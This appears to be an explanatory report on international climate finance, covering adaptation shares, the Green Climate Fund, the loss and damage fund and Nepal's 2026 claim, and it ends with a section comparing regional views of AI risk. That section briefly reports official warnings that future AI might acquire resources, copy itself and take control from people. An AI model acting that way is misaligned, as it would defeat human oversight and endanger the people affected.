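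Counting loans at face value also gives governments a reason to lend. A government willing to give away $24 million can report either a $24 million grant or a $100 million loan. This incentive favours projects that can repay, which are mostly mitigation. By Oxfam's method, rich countries gave away slightly more for adaptation in 2024 ($14.4–18.2 billion) than for mitigation ($13.6–16.8 billion), because adaptation money more often comes as grants. Adaptation's share is 25% by the official count and a little over 40% by Oxfam's.

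### Country deals on coal

Rich countries also made large mitigation deals, called Just Energy Transition Partnerships, with individual countries that depend on coal. In 2021 Britain, France, Germany, the United States and the EU promised South Africa $8.5 billion over three to five years to help it move away from coal and support the workers affected. In 2022 a wider group of donors promised Indonesia $20 billion and Vietnam $15.5 billion, with private banks due to supply about half of each. Senegal's deal, for €2.5 billion, followed in 2023.

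Only about 4% of South Africa's original package was grants. France and Germany each lent the country €300 million in late 2022, but most payments came slowly. In March 2025, when donors had delivered well under half of the promised money, the United States withdrew from the South African, Indonesian and Vietnamese deals. The other governments stayed in. The United States had promised South Africa just over $1 billion, nearly all as commercial investment.

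These deals went to middle-income countries with large power sectors, where a dollar could cut a lot of emissions, rather than to countries like Tuvalu, which has no coal plants to close.

### The Green Climate Fund's two halves

The Green Climate Fund has a firmer rule for dividing its money. Rich and developing countries hold equal numbers of seats on its 24-member board, as they do on the ozone fund's committee. In 2014, before it had approved any projects, the board decided to aim over time for an equal split between mitigation and adaptation. It also decided that at least half of the adaptation money should go to especially vulnerable countries, including the least developed countries, small island states and African states.

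The board measures the split in grant equivalent, which makes the rule less demanding than it sounds. Suppose the fund gives a $100 million grant for a sea wall and lends to solar farms on terms that make a quarter of each loan equivalent to a grant. It could then lend the solar farms $400 million and still report an equal split.

In practice the Green Climate Fund has done better than its rule requires. By July 2026 adaptation had 60% of the portfolio in grant equivalent, $8.0 billion against $5.3 billion for mitigation, according to the fund's *Portfolio dashboard* (2026). At face value the two were almost equal, at $10.3 billion and $10.1 billion. Vulnerable countries had 65% of the adaptation money in grant equivalent, above the required half. However, this category includes all of Africa, so Egypt qualifies as well as Tuvalu.

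In Tuvalu, for example, the Green Climate Fund paid $36 million for a project that has created 7.3 hectares of new land at Funafuti, the capital. According to the fund, the project protects 60% of the island's population from rising seas and storm surges.

By July 2026, the fund had paid out $6.9 billion of the $20.4 billion its board had approved. Some delay is normal because the fund pays for large works in stages, but it also used to take more than two years on average to comment on a project outline, which it has since cut to less than two months. International bodies such as UN agencies and development banks run 264 of its 359 projects, and national institutions in the recipient countries run only 57. A small ministry can therefore have little say over the budget of a large project in its country.

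### Doubling, then tripling

The equal split between mitigation and adaptation applies to a small part of climate finance. All the multilateral climate funds and some smaller agencies together supplied $7.2 billion in 2024, about 5% of the official total. Developing countries sought dollar targets for the rest.

At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, the parties urged rich countries to at least double their adaptation finance from its 2019 level by 2025. The OECD puts public adaptation finance in 2019 at $18.8 billion, so the goal was about $38 billion, which negotiators usually round to $40 billion. In 2024 rich countries were $5.8 billion short and needed an 18% rise in 2025 to reach the goal. They probably missed it, because the United States and several European governments cut aid that year. Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025) projected that total public climate finance would fall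 to $73–79 billion in 2025, from $95.3 billion in 2022.

At COP29 in Baku in 2024, the parties replaced the $100 billion goal with one of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, and called for $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources. Rich countries agreed to "take the lead" on the $300 billion, without saying how much of it they would supply. Kowalzig and colleagues point out that the new goal counts everything the development banks provide, whereas the old one counted only the part that rich countries' contributions support. Some of the increase therefore comes from a change in accounting.

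The Baku goal has no fixed share for adaptation. The least developed countries had asked for a guaranteed $220 billion a year and the small island states for $39 billion, and both groups walked out of a meeting before accepting a text that guaranteed neither amount. The decision only mentioned the rising cost of adaptation and the importance of grants, according to Watson, Schalatek and Evéquoz (2026), in *Climate Finance Thematic Briefing*. It also called for efforts to triple the yearly payments of the UN climate funds by 2030, which would apply the Green Climate Fund's rule to more money.

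At COP30 in 2025, developing countries asked for $120 billion a year for adaptation by 2030. They got a call for "efforts to at least triple adaptation finance" by 2035 that did not specify the amount to be tripled. Tripling the Glasgow goal of $40 billion gives $120 billion, but tripling what rich countries provided in 2019 gives $56 billion.

Developing countries went to Antalya to settle the baseline for the adaptation finance goal. According to *Parties clash over adaptation finance* (Hong, 2026), their negotiators argued that they could not plan around a goal with no baseline, timetable or way of tracking it. Rich countries proposed having no text on the subject. According to Power Shift Africa's *Week One Recap*, the EU, Britain and Norway wanted to discuss it only in the separate finance talks. African governments had asked for it to have its own agenda item.

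A draft in the second week called for $120 billion a year by 2035. It also proposed that the convention's finance committee calculate the baseline using Oxfam's method. That would have been a big change, because Oxfam estimated that adaptation finance in 2024 was worth only $14.5–18 billion. If the $120 billion also had to be in grant equivalent, rich countries would have had to give away seven or eight times as much as they did that year.

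By 19 November the $120 billion figure had disappeared from both the finance and the adaptation drafts. Carbon Brief's *Slimmed-down climate finance text lands* (2026) reports that the finance text shrank from 11 pages to two, losing both the developing countries' proposal for dividing the bill among rich countries and the rich countries' proposal that wealthier developing countries start paying. The parties eventually adopted decisions on finance and adaptation, which Chatterjee and Kung call weak, but left the $120 billion undecided.

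It is fair to ask who else should pay. Adaptation finance from one developing country to another, partly through development banks, rose from $3.8 billion in 2019 to $9.6 billion in 2024, according to Xinhua's *UNEP urges increase in adaptation financing as climate risks intensify* (2026). But developing countries have little reason to accept a formal duty to pay while rich countries refuse to say how much they themselves must pay.

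All of these sums are small next to the estimated need. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. In 2024 they received $28.2–31.7 billion in public money from rich countries, about a tenth of that. UNEP calculates that tripling adaptation finance would cover 20–29% of the need, depending on the baseline and the accounting. Africa needs about $102 billion a year and received $14.8 billion in 2023, more than half of it as loans, according to CARE Climate Change's *Operationalising the Tripling of Adaptation Finance by 2035* (2026).

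Estimates of adaptation need are uncertain. UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Slow climate adaptation threatening lives and economies* explains that UNEP's 2025 report gave $310 billion from cost models and $365 billion from countries' own plans. Governments that hope for money have a reason to estimate high. But even if the true need were half of UNEP's latest figure, it would be about five times what rich countries provided in 2024.

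### Shares and sums

The Green Climate Fund's board could keep to its split because it approves every project. The rule was an incompletely theorized agreement, so members also did not have to argue at each meeting over whether a solar farm or a sea wall matters more. No board controls the rest of the climate money. Each donor parliament sets its own budget, and each development bank lends where it expects repayment.

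The rule could not determine how much money the fund would have. By the end of 2025, governments had pledged $30.0 billion to the fund since its creation and deposited $23.8 billion, according to Watson and colleagues. The Trump administration cancelled a $3 billion US pledge in early 2025 (Climate Funds Update, 2026), which left less for both mitigation and adaptation.

A government can also raise its adaptation share without helping anyone, by cutting its mitigation spending. Adaptation received 34% of the official total in 2020, about $28 billion, and 25% in 2024, $34.7 billion, so vulnerable countries got more money in the year with the lower share. Neither half of the fund's portfolio compensates anyone for loss and damage.

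## The loss and damage fund, 1991 to 2026

In December 1991, while governments were still negotiating the climate convention in Geneva, Vanuatu proposed on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) that industrial countries pay into an insurance pool to compensate for damage from rising seas. The parties did not agree on a loss and damage fund until 2022, and contributions to it are voluntary.

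### The insurance pool of 1991

The islands wanted compulsory contributions set by a formula, which they adapted from a 1963 convention on sharing the cost of nuclear accidents. Half of a country's payment would depend on its share of the industrial countries' income and half on its share of their carbon dioxide emissions, according to the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Consolidated Working Document* (1991):

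payment = size of the pool × (share of income + share of emissions) ÷ 2

Suppose the pool needed $10 billion, roughly 0.05% of rich countries' combined income at the time. A country with 30% of the income and 40% of the emissions would pay 35%, or $3.5 billion. A cleaner country with 20% of the income and 10% of the emissions would pay $1.5 billion.

The islands argued that this would encourage industrial countries to cut emissions, but the incentive would have been weak. If the first country cut its emissions by a quarter and the others' stayed the same, its share would fall from 40% to a third. It would save about $330 million, which the others would have to make up. If the group emitted 12 billion tons a year, the saving would be about 28 cents for each ton cut. If every country cut by a quarter, the shares would stay the same and no country would save anything.

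No country would have paid into the fund for at least ten years, by which time scientists expected to know much more about the effects of warming. Contributions would then start only if the sea was rising at an agreed rate. An island could claim a year after the global sea level and the level on its own coast had both passed agreed thresholds. The islands left the rate and the thresholds blank for negotiation. AOSIS's *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991) calculated that a fund set up in 2002 and invested at 5% above inflation would grow more than fourfold in thirty years.

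Officials would value land and property in advance, so that countries would not have to argue about the value after a loss. The islands wanted the valuation to cover more than market prices, because people on a small island with hardly any economy could still lose their homeland and the fishing grounds around it. The pool would pay for land that people had to abandon, while a separate climate fund would pay for sea walls. When assessing a claim, the pool's managers would ask whether the country could reasonably have prevented the loss with the money it had.

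The proposal was milder than its reputation suggests. Linnerooth-Bayer, Mace and Verheyen point out in *Insurance-Related Actions and Risk Assessment in the Context of the UNFCCC* (2003) that the proposal ignored past emissions, so Britain would have paid nothing extra for having industrialised first. They describe it as a compensation fund rather than a liability scheme, because no island would have had to prove that a particular country had harmed it.

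### Thirty years without money

Industrial countries refused anyway, mainly because they feared that paying for damage would amount to admitting legal responsibility for it, and that the claims would have no ceiling. All that survived in the convention was an instruction to "consider" actions, including insurance, to help developing countries. In 2001 the parties asked for two workshops on the subject, which the UN climate secretariat postponed for lack of money.

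Loss and damage became a major issue again at COP19 in Warsaw in 2013, days after Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines. The G77 and China walked out of a late-night session over it. The parties then created the Warsaw International Mechanism, whose committee gathers knowledge, coordinates the organisations involved and is supposed to "enhance action and support", but has no money to give out. Two years later loss and damage got its own article in the Paris Agreement, but paragraph 51 of the decision adopting the Agreement ruled out using that article as a basis for compensation.

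In 2019 governments added the Santiago network, which connects vulnerable countries with experts who can, for example, help them assess their losses. It arranged its first assistance, for Vanuatu, in 2025, thirty-four years after Vanuatu's original proposal.

At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, the G77 and China asked for a finance facility for loss and damage. The United States and the EU refused, and the developing countries had to settle for a dialogue, a series of yearly discussions due to end in 2024. Scotland, which was not a party to the talks, became the first government to pledge money for loss and damage, promising £2 million.

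### How the G77 won a fund

In the summer of 2022, floods in Pakistan killed more than 1,700 people, affected 33 million and caused about $30 billion in damage and economic losses. Pakistan also chaired the G77 and China that year, so its climate minister, Sherry Rehman, and its chief negotiator, Nabeel Munir, could support the bloc's oldest unmet demand with a current example from their own country.

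They first had to get the subject onto the agenda of COP27, which opened in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, on 6 November. After negotiators argued through the night before, rich countries agreed to discuss funding on the understanding that the outcome would not involve liability or compensation. The islands had effectively offered this in 1991, when they proposed a pool instead of lawsuits.

The bloc held together for the whole conference, partly because other countries would pay for a fund. Saudi Arabia and Tuvalu disagree about oil, but both could support one on those terms. Rich countries preferred existing channels, such as humanitarian aid and insurance schemes, and said that a new fund would take years to set up.

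On 17 November Frans Timmermans, who led the EU's team, changed course and offered to accept a fund if the money went to the most vulnerable countries, a broad group of donors contributed (he had China in mind), and the conference also promised faster emission cuts, including a peak in global emissions by 2025. He was trying to separate the small islands and poorest countries, which wanted both the fund and the cuts, from the large emitters in the developing countries' bloc. The offer also left the United States nearly alone in opposition, and the Americans gave way two days later.

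On 20 November the parties agreed to set up the fund. The EU got its first condition, since the fund is for developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable", although nobody defined the phrase. It got part of the second, because the parties told a committee to look for additional sources of money, but no new country had to pay. It did not get the emission cuts, and Timmermans complained about this in the closing session. The G77 had shown that it could win by staying united, but the fund it had won had no money in it.

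### The fund's design

A committee of ten members from developed countries and fourteen from developing countries spent 2023 working out how the fund would operate. Developing countries wanted it to cover everything from emergency response to long-term rebuilding, while developed countries wanted it to fill a few gaps left by other institutions, such as help for people who have to move. Developed countries also suggested separate sub-funds, which would have let donors choose what their money paid for, but developing countries wanted a single pool of money. The parties launched the fund on the first day of COP28, in Dubai, and left most of these disputes for its board to settle.

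Developing countries, the fund's recipients, hold 14 of the 26 seats on its board. The World Bank will host the fund's staff and hold its money until at least COP33. Developing countries had opposed this, fearing that the fund would answer to the Bank instead of the climate convention. Rich countries argued that using the Bank would get the fund started sooner and attract more money.

The claim about speed looks doubtful. Under its agreement with the World Bank, the board may send money through a national institution only after it has judged, by a process the Bank finds satisfactory, that the institution's standards equal a development bank's. In July 2026 the board could not agree on who should sign even the small grants meant to help countries prepare their requests. South Africa's member, Richard Sherman, said the board was "at a crisis point" (Hong, 2026, *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting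 Reveals Friction over World Bank Role*).

The board had also spent its first year on legal arrangements and hiring. At its meeting in Barbados in April 2025, members still disagreed on a start-up phase the day before they were due to leave. A colleague named Thompson told them "I am now prepared to lock you in this room", according to Devex's *Inside the loss and damage fund's first year and what comes next*. By the next day they had agreed on the Barbados Implementation Modalities, which set aside $250 million for grants of $5–20 million each, with at least half of the money for small island states and the least developed countries. Governments had six months to apply, until 15 June 2026.

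### What came in and what went out

Governments pledged about $661 million in Dubai and little more afterwards. By May 2026 the total was $822 million from 27 contributors. Two months later the fund had $474 million available, and about two-fifths of the pledged money had not arrived. The unpaid money comprised $128 million covered by signed agreements and $197 million that was not, according to World Bank figures in Palmuu (2026), in *Loss & Damage Fund*.

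Developing countries submitted 176 requests totalling $2.8 billion, far more than the fund had. In July the board increased funding for the start-up phase to $342 million, enough for about 21 requests of average size, although the least developed countries alone had submitted 62. The staff had finished processing four requests, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, worth $77 million. The board did not consider them, because members wanted a more varied first package. It postponed its first approvals from October to 15–18 December 2026.

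Antigua and Barbuda's member, Ruleta Camacho-Thomas, complained that the board was "trading off on people's lives". The co-chairs warned that the fund could run out of money by the end of 2027. Developed countries nevertheless rejected a pledging event in 2026 and tried to have the board encourage rather than urge new contributions.

Estimates of the need are hundreds of times larger than the fund. Climate Funds Update (2026) quotes a 2023 estimate by Richards and colleagues that loss and damage in developing countries could cost $447–894 billion a year by 2030. The Loss and Damage Collaboration, which campaigns for more money, quotes scientists' projection of $395 billion for 2025 in *What Happened on Loss and Damage at COP 30?* (2025) and gives its own figure of at least $724 billion a year. Even at $395 billion a year, all the pledges since 2023 would cover about eighteen hours of losses.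 The estimates vary with how much of each disaster researchers attribute to warming and how they price losses that have no market value, and they are too far apart to be much use for setting a budget.

### Nepal's claim

On 26 August 2026 an avalanche of ice and rock in the Himalayas sent floods through valleys in Tibet and Nepal. More than 1,400 people died and over 5,000 were missing, according to The New Indian Express' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026). Scientists trace the avalanche largely to thawing permafrost and retreating glaciers. Sceptics point to geology and to recent building along the river, according to Awale's *Not the best climate for climate finance*. Both explanations can be partly right, since warming may have loosened the slope while roads, houses and hydropower plants put more people in the water's path. A court would have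 to weigh these causes before awarding damages. One advantage of the fund is that its board can help without doing so.

Two Nepali ministers wrote to the fund five days after the flood. Nepal sought $20 million, the most a country can request in one application. Its government estimated the loss at $2.69 billion or more and the cost of recovery and rebuilding at $4.71 billion or more, according to the campaign Fill The Fund's press release *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026). The $20 million is 0.4% of the cost of recovery and rebuilding, or about $330 for each of the 60,000 people the flood directly affected.

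The fund could not consider the request, because its call for applications had closed ten weeks before the flood. On 2 September board members from Africa, the Asia-Pacific region and the least developed countries asked for an emergency meeting. It took place online on 22 October and was the fund's first extraordinary meeting. The board provisionally set aside $20 million, plus $1.6 million for oversight fees, and agreed to let Nepal apply outside the normal period.

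Nepal still has to submit a proposal and the board has to approve it, with no firm timetable. Until then Nepal has to find the money elsewhere, and it was taking on more loans to rebuild, according to The Kathmandu Post's *After Nepal’s recent disaster, it wants to test whether COP31 can deliver* (2026).

Some developed countries insisted that the decision was an exception. The EU's Jan Dusík said that the board could learn from it but that it was "not a precedent". Ali Tauqeer Sheikh of Pakistan answered, "Please do not define the boundaries for learning." Rich countries had practical reasons for caution: the start-up phase was supposed to test different methods, and a few more disasters on this scale could use up the uncommitted money. But the fund's purpose includes responding to extreme weather, which can happen outside an application period.

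### Rapid payment at Antalya

Developing countries took the question to COP31 less than three weeks later. An early draft asked the board to give priority to procedures for rapid payment and to consider "indicators and triggers" that would release money after an extreme event. China wanted a deadline, so that the next disaster would not require another emergency meeting. The EU, Britain, Canada and New Zealand said at the outset that the conference should not give the fund new instructions. The EU later called the wording on rapid payment "micro-managing", according to *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026).

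The chairs of the talks removed the explicit mention despite objections from Latin American countries, the least developed countries and the Philippines. The final text only encourages the board to draw lessons from its first grants and its emergency meeting. It also leaves out a sentence developing countries wanted, recognising that the fund needs adequate and predictable money. In the same two weeks, the EU had allied with several small island states on fossil fuels, but not on paying for loss and damage.

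Officials could revive part of the 1991 proposal by agreeing in advance on a measurement that triggers payment. Jamaica already had such cover when Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025. Its catastrophe bond, a form of insurance sold to investors, was due to pay out if a storm's central air pressure fell below a set level, and it brought Jamaica $150 million within months. More than a year after the hurricane, the loss and damage fund still had not decided on Jamaica's request. However, a storm can cause terrible damage while just missing the threshold, and triggers would be harder to use for an unusual event like Nepal's avalanche than for a hurricane.

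Moving faster would not solve the fund's shortage of money. Its executive director, Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, told Pacific leaders in Antalya that the fund must go "from being ridiculous to being relevant" and that grants alone could not meet the need, according to PINA's *Global Loss and Damage Fund Chief assures Pacific of real financial action* (2026).

### The Court's opinion

Vanuatu had meanwhile pursued the question of responsibility outside the climate talks. A campaign begun by Pacific law students led the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what states owe one another over climate change. In July 2025 the judges unanimously found that states have a duty under general international law, in addition to their treaty duties, to take care to prevent serious harm to the climate. This duty also applies to countries outside the treaties. A government may breach it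 by failing to take appropriate action on emissions, including through its decisions on producing or subsidising fossil fuels.

The Court confirmed that the ordinary rules on state responsibility still apply. It also rejected the common defence that a state is not responsible because many others contributed to the harm. To win compensation, an injured country must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and its loss.

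A hypothetical case shows how much that link matters. Suppose a court accepted that warming caused half of Nepal's $2.69 billion loss, and that one country's unlawful emissions accounted for 2% of the warming. If the court divided liability in proportion, that country would owe about $27 million, more than the fund has set aside for Nepal. But no court has adopted this method. The United States, China and Russia also do not accept the International Court's general jurisdiction, so Nepal might have nowhere to sue them.

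The opinion therefore changed the argument over compensation more than the payments. Rich countries had kept compensation out of the climate agreements for decades to avoid liability. The Court advised that they could be liable anyway, but it did not make contributions to the fund compulsory. At COP30, Vanuatu and other developing countries wanted the decisions to refer to the opinion, but none of them does. A finance ministry might now consider a pool with fixed contributions, like the one Vanuatu proposed in 1991, safer than an unknown number of lawsuits, provided that claimants accepted the pool as a substitute.

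### Has the fund succeeded?

The fund's defenders can point out that it exists at all, after rich countries refused for three decades to discuss one. It gives grants, while two-thirds of public climate finance comes as loans. Recipients have a majority on its board. Since April 2026 its rules have allowed it to pay directly into national budgets, so governments could avoid the international intermediaries that run most Green Climate Fund projects. It is also not unusually slow. The Green Climate Fund approved its first projects five years after the parties created it, and this fund may approve its first after four.

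The case against the fund is that it had paid nothing to any country by late October 2026. Its first approvals are due in December, but they will not be payments either. Families who lost their homes need help in much less than four years, though that might be a reasonable time to prepare for a hospital or a solar farm. The fund also has no dependable income. The United States, which had pledged only $17.5 million, left the board in 2025, and no rule determines what anyone else should give.

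Rich countries agreed to contribute regularly to the ozone fund because India and China could have undermined that treaty by staying out. Nepal and Tuvalu emit too little to have that leverage, and paying for their losses does not prevent future warming. Their case rests on rich countries' responsibility for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit may become more useful to them than anything they can offer in the climate talks.

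## Which AI risks worry which regions, and whether one worry crowds out another

Most frontier AI comes from rich countries and China. Official documents and opinion surveys support only part of the common assumption that rich countries also worry most about catastrophe and that poorer ones worry about fraud, lost jobs and surveillance. If the assumption were true, AI talks would divide much as the climate talks did over mitigation and loss and damage.

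### What governments put first

The African Union comes closest to the stereotype. In July 2024 its Executive Council endorsed a continental AI strategy, which is not binding on its 55 members. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the four kinds of risk the strategy covers. Environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies. System-level risks include bias and poor data protection, and structural risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI. Risks to African values include misinformation and the loss of native knowledge. AI escaping human control is not among the four. Okolo and Raji connect the environmental concerns to mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria, for which they mainly blame companies from rich countries.

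Brazil's priorities are similar. In December 2024 its Senate passed a bill that would ban social scoring and set special requirements for AI used in hiring, health care and policing.

India and China fit the stereotype less well. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list malicious uses such as deepfakes first, then discrimination, but they also include loss of control over AI systems. A Chinese standards committee went further in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, warning that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from people. This warning came last in a long list, but a year later the committee made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. China's binding rules, however, deal mostly with the content that AI produces. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist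 values".

Most of the EU's detailed AI rules address present harms. Its AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and closely regulates others, such as systems that sort job applicants. The Act also places extra duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. An accompanying code of practice lists four dangers they must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

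The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put American leadership in AI first. It directed officials to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It did not include loss of control among the risks to test for, although it called for research on how to control AI.

Loss of control appears in documents from India and China, which negotiate alongside the developing countries on climate, but not in the American list of dangers to test for. A country's place in the AI industry may influence its concerns more than its income does. China and the United States have companies that train frontier models and India wants some, while most African governments use AI that others have built. Six cases are too few to prove this, and the order of topics in a document shows only what its drafters chose to emphasise, which can differ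 a good deal from what a government does.

### What governments have done

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers actions as well as documents. Researchers in 135 countries and jurisdictions answered up to 382 questions each about laws, policies and programmes between November 2023 and September 2025. The results feed into 38 indicators in five areas of equal weight: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the government's own use of AI. Within each area, government policy counts for 60% of the score and the work of civil society for 10%. The other 30% reflects background conditions, such as the rule of law and digital skills, and comes from existing datasets. A country loses points if there is credible evidence that its government has used AI in unacceptably dangerous ways, such as mass surveillance by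 face recognition.

A country with 20 points for policy, 40 for civil society and 60 for background conditions in every area would score 12 + 4 + 18 = 34 out of 100 before any penalty. The world average is about 35. Developed countries average 55 and developing countries 27.

Some of that gap comes from wealth and older institutions. If developed countries scored 30 points higher on background conditions, for instance, they would be 9 points ahead overall even with identical AI policies.

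Developing countries are adding policies quickly. Since the first edition of the index in 2024, the average number of topics their national frameworks cover has risen from 2.5 to 4.7, compared with a rise from 8.2 to 11.1 in developed countries. But 78% of the coverage in developing countries is non-binding, against 42% in developed ones. Adams and colleagues found evidence that governments were carrying out their frameworks in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% of those in developing countries.

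The index has no indicator for catastrophic risk. The closest one covers safety and security, an area in which about 30 countries gained their first framework between the two editions. Two-thirds of these countries are outside Europe, including Ethiopia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru. Governments outside the rich world are evidently interested in AI safety, although these frameworks mostly aim to make systems reliable and hard to hack.

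Protection against present harms is patchier. Only 36% of countries have frameworks on AI-made misinformation and violence, 29% have frameworks on workers' protection, and 18% require the government to disclose its algorithms. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence of unacceptably dangerous government use of AI in 35 countries, rich and poor, from Germany and the United States to Uganda and Myanmar. They acknowledge the count may be biased, because such cases come to light more easily in open societies.

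They conclude that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and neglect harm to people. That fits the complaint that work on technical safety has pushed aside protecting people. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a ministry can copy a technical standard more easily than it can restrain its own police.

### What the public fears

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans and found that many people choose a middle option when offered one, which shrinks the share with a positive view. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

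About half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), compared with a median of 34% across the 25 countries surveyed. The median was 42% for people equally concerned and excited, and 16% for those mainly excited. Pew surveyed 37 countries in 2026, and Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports pessimism about jobs and inequality, with concern especially widespread in high-income countries. Income does not explain everything, since about half of Brazilians were also mainly concerned in the 2025 survey.

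Gallup's 37-country survey and Pew's asked different questions but found a similar pattern across countries. Their results can seem contradictory because Gallup found that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the countries, as *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports. Wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

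Few of these questions separate catastrophe from present harms, but a poll by the company Public First asked what people feared. Job loss, misuse and loss of human control were among the most common answers, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Respondents were most negative in the United States and Canada, and most positive in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil.

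Worry about AI of every kind therefore seems higher in rich countries, including worry about jobs, which is a present harm. People in poorer countries are, on the whole, more hopeful, and the surveys do not show them ranking present harms above catastrophe. They can also disagree with their governments. The African Union puts environmental damage among its four main kinds of risk, but South Africans, like Indonesians, Thais and Colombians, are among the publics most willing to accept AI despite the harm it does to the environment, according to Ipsos (2026). All four publics are also among the most worried about environmental collapse in general.

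The hopefulness may partly reflect who answers the surveys. Ipsos interviews people in about 30 countries, mostly online. In countries such as India, Indonesia and South Africa, its samples are more urban, better educated and better connected than the population, so they leave out many of the people with the least to gain from AI. Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that awareness of AI varies so much that a question that is clear in one country can confuse people in another. People who have never used a chatbot may also have no settled opinion to report.

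### Two arguments from the Global South

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) give six arguments that poorer countries have more reason than rich ones to worry about highly capable AI. They define it as systems that do economically valuable mental work at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years.

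The first worry is economic. Many poorer countries have tried to grow by exporting goods and services produced with cheap labour. AI can already do some of the call-centre and computer work that companies in rich countries send abroad, and robots may later do the factory work. If those companies bring the work home, poorer countries lose export income, while most of the profit from AI goes to the countries that build it.

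The second risk is war. Africa, Asia and the Middle East have had the most armed conflicts involving states for forty years, and AI lets small groups attack with swarms of drones. Abungu and colleagues consider the objection that such groups lack the computing power and expertise. They reply that smugglers or foreign backers can supply the weapons, as Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have allegedly done in Sudan, and that prices fall over time.

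Their third reason is the risk of dictatorship. An autocrat needs people to watch dissidents and break up protests, and those people sometimes refuse. AI would make surveillance cheap and might never refuse an order. Many poorer countries have weak courts, few data protection laws and underfunded civil society groups, so an autocrat there would face fewer obstacles.

The fourth reason is manipulation. Surveys find that people in Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do, and Abungu and colleagues think this trust makes them easier to deceive. They add that lower levels of schooling make the problem worse. This is the weakest of the six reasons, because the evidence on schooling comes from studies of who believes false information, not of who is persuaded by AI.

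The fifth reason is cultural. Companies train models mostly on text that reflects Western norms. Abungu and colleagues argue that the usual ways of correcting a model afterwards, which rely on human judgments or a written set of principles, tie it further to Western culture. They also doubt that later training on local data can change its basic judgments. The sixth reason, that an AI pursuing the wrong goals could cause mass death or even extinction, is the only one that people who warn about catastrophe usually raise. Abungu and colleagues consider mass death especially unjust where the technology was developed elsewhere and mainly benefits others.

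The other five dangers are larger versions of problems these countries already have, so much of the useful preparation for them would also help now. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues, as Kasirzadeh later did, that present harms can add to existential risk.

Abungu and colleagues doubt that national rules can do much, because people can get around website blocks and the data centres may be abroad. They want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and to form coalitions that press companies and Western governments while the technology is still taking shape.

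Other writers see a danger in following an agenda set by rich countries. Singh and Vale, writing before the quarrel of 2023, think this agenda hides dangers that poorer countries already face, such as armed drones. Okolo and Raji are more concerned with dependence. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. Training a leading model costs many millions of dollars, so most countries have to use systems designed elsewhere. They often adopt foreign rules too, because EU regulations spread far beyond Europe. Okolo and Raji want more money for education and research, and more influence for regional bodies.

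The two positions are compatible on most points. Abungu and colleagues, like the African Union, list job loss, damage to democracy and the erosion of local culture among the risks. The positions differ on what a small ministry should do first. A ministry with five people who understand AI could assign them to study systems that do not yet exist or to check the software in its own hospitals, and Abungu and colleagues themselves say that such expertise is scarce.

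### Does one worry crowd out another?

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms depends on several steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which in turn reduce attention to present harms. The first step is doubtful because the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. The second is also doubtful because investment does not by itself stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

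In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how news headlines about AI affect readers. Their three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, included 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about present harms such as bias, and others read five about benefits. A control group read none. All participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

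People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If that worry had displaced others, they should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. In the first experiment they instead rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second they rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but after correction for the many hypotheses tested, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). The drop did not recur when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with 4,800 new participants. In that last experiment people also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

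This is good evidence of how a few headlines affect readers over the next few minutes, but it is weak evidence about years of news coverage or about countries outside the United States and Britain. Participants could also rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a minister with one speech or one grant to give has to choose between them.

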